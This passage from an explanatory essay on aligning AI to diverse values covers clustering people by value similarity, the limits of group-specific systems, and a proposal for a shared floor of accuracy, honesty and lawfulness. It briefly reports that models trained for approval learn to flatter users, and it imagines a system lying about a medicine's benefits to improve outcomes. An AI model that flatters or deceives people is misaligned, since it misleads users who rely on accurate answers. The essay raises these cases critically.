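At the lowest tolerance, the algorithm produced one large group and many small ones, often with a single member. With eight groups, the policy of making the municipality a sustainable energy provider for the whole country ranked first in one group and last in another, a conflict that a single ranking would have hidden. In a second test, on survey data from 36 European countries, the median tolerance produced two groups. One was mainly eastern European countries, plus Italy and Portugal, and gave more weight to religion. The other was mostly western European and more permissive.

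Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that people's utilities were substantially higher than under methods that impose one agreement. But utility here measures how close the group's values are to a person's own, so smaller groups of similar people tend to score better. Putting each of the 876 participants in a group of one would give a perfect score without resolving any disagreement. The researchers also set the tolerances from the distances in the data, without asking participants how far they would compromise, so the number of groups is weak evidence of how many agreements people would accept.

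Even well-chosen groups may have to share a decision. A municipality can adopt different energy policies in different areas only if people with similar values live near one another and the policies don't interfere. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a national government that needs one system for all its citizens. They also warn that separate systems with different goals could conflict. A hospital could let each ward choose its own exponent, but this wouldn't work if two wards shared nurses and needed the same nurse on the same night.

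### A shared floor with variation above it

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) proposes fixing a few requirements for every system and allowing variation beyond them. A system would aim for competence, meaning it solves the user's actual problem, within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Communities could still have different languages, conventions and priorities within those constraints.

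Kazeev and Phan mainly argue that people's immediate feedback often conflicts with what they say they want. Most people want accurate answers but tend to reward agreement, so a model trained for approval learns to flatter them. Asking more people does not help if they share the mistake. Kazeev and Phan would test accuracy against forecasts and known facts, and judge a business plan by whether the business succeeds. Their argument is a good reason not to settle factual questions by adding up preferences.

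The constraints limit how a system may pursue competence, and good results do not justify exceptions. Suppose a patient would be more likely to take a medicine if the system exaggerated its benefits. A system that considered only health outcomes might learn to lie. Under the proposal, the system could choose its emphasis and timing, as an honest doctor would, but could not say something it internally represents as false. When no useful answer meets all the constraints, the system can refuse.

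Lawfulness is harder to define, but Kazeev and Phan mean mainly that a system should not help people evade predictable, evenly applied rules, for example by arranging bribes or fabricating evidence. They do not claim that every law is just. If a law requires a system to leave something out, as European privacy law sometimes does, they would have it omit as little as possible and disclose the omission where the law allows. If a law requires a false statement, they would have the system decline to discuss the topic. If the law forbids even silence, the developer must obey or leave the market.

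A floor of this kind would improve the hospital's system whichever exponent it used. The system would have to report each nurse's utilities honestly, disclose who loses from a roster and obey limits on working hours. But (6, 4, 3) and (4, 4, 4) could both meet these requirements, which would leave Grace and Ruth's disagreement unresolved. Kazeev and Phan accept that choices between contested goals remain above the floor, and they treat them as legitimate trade-offs. Their example is educational advice, which one could judge by its effect on earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion.

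Using the floor still requires deciding who has the authority to set it. Kazeev and Phan defend it as what people want from AI when they reflect, which raises the question of whose reflection counts. Lawfulness also gives influence to whoever makes and enforces the law, and those people may have excluded some of the stakeholders. A developer can justify the floor more easily than a complete welfare function because it settles fewer questions. The developer should still let the people affected by the system challenge where the floor is set.
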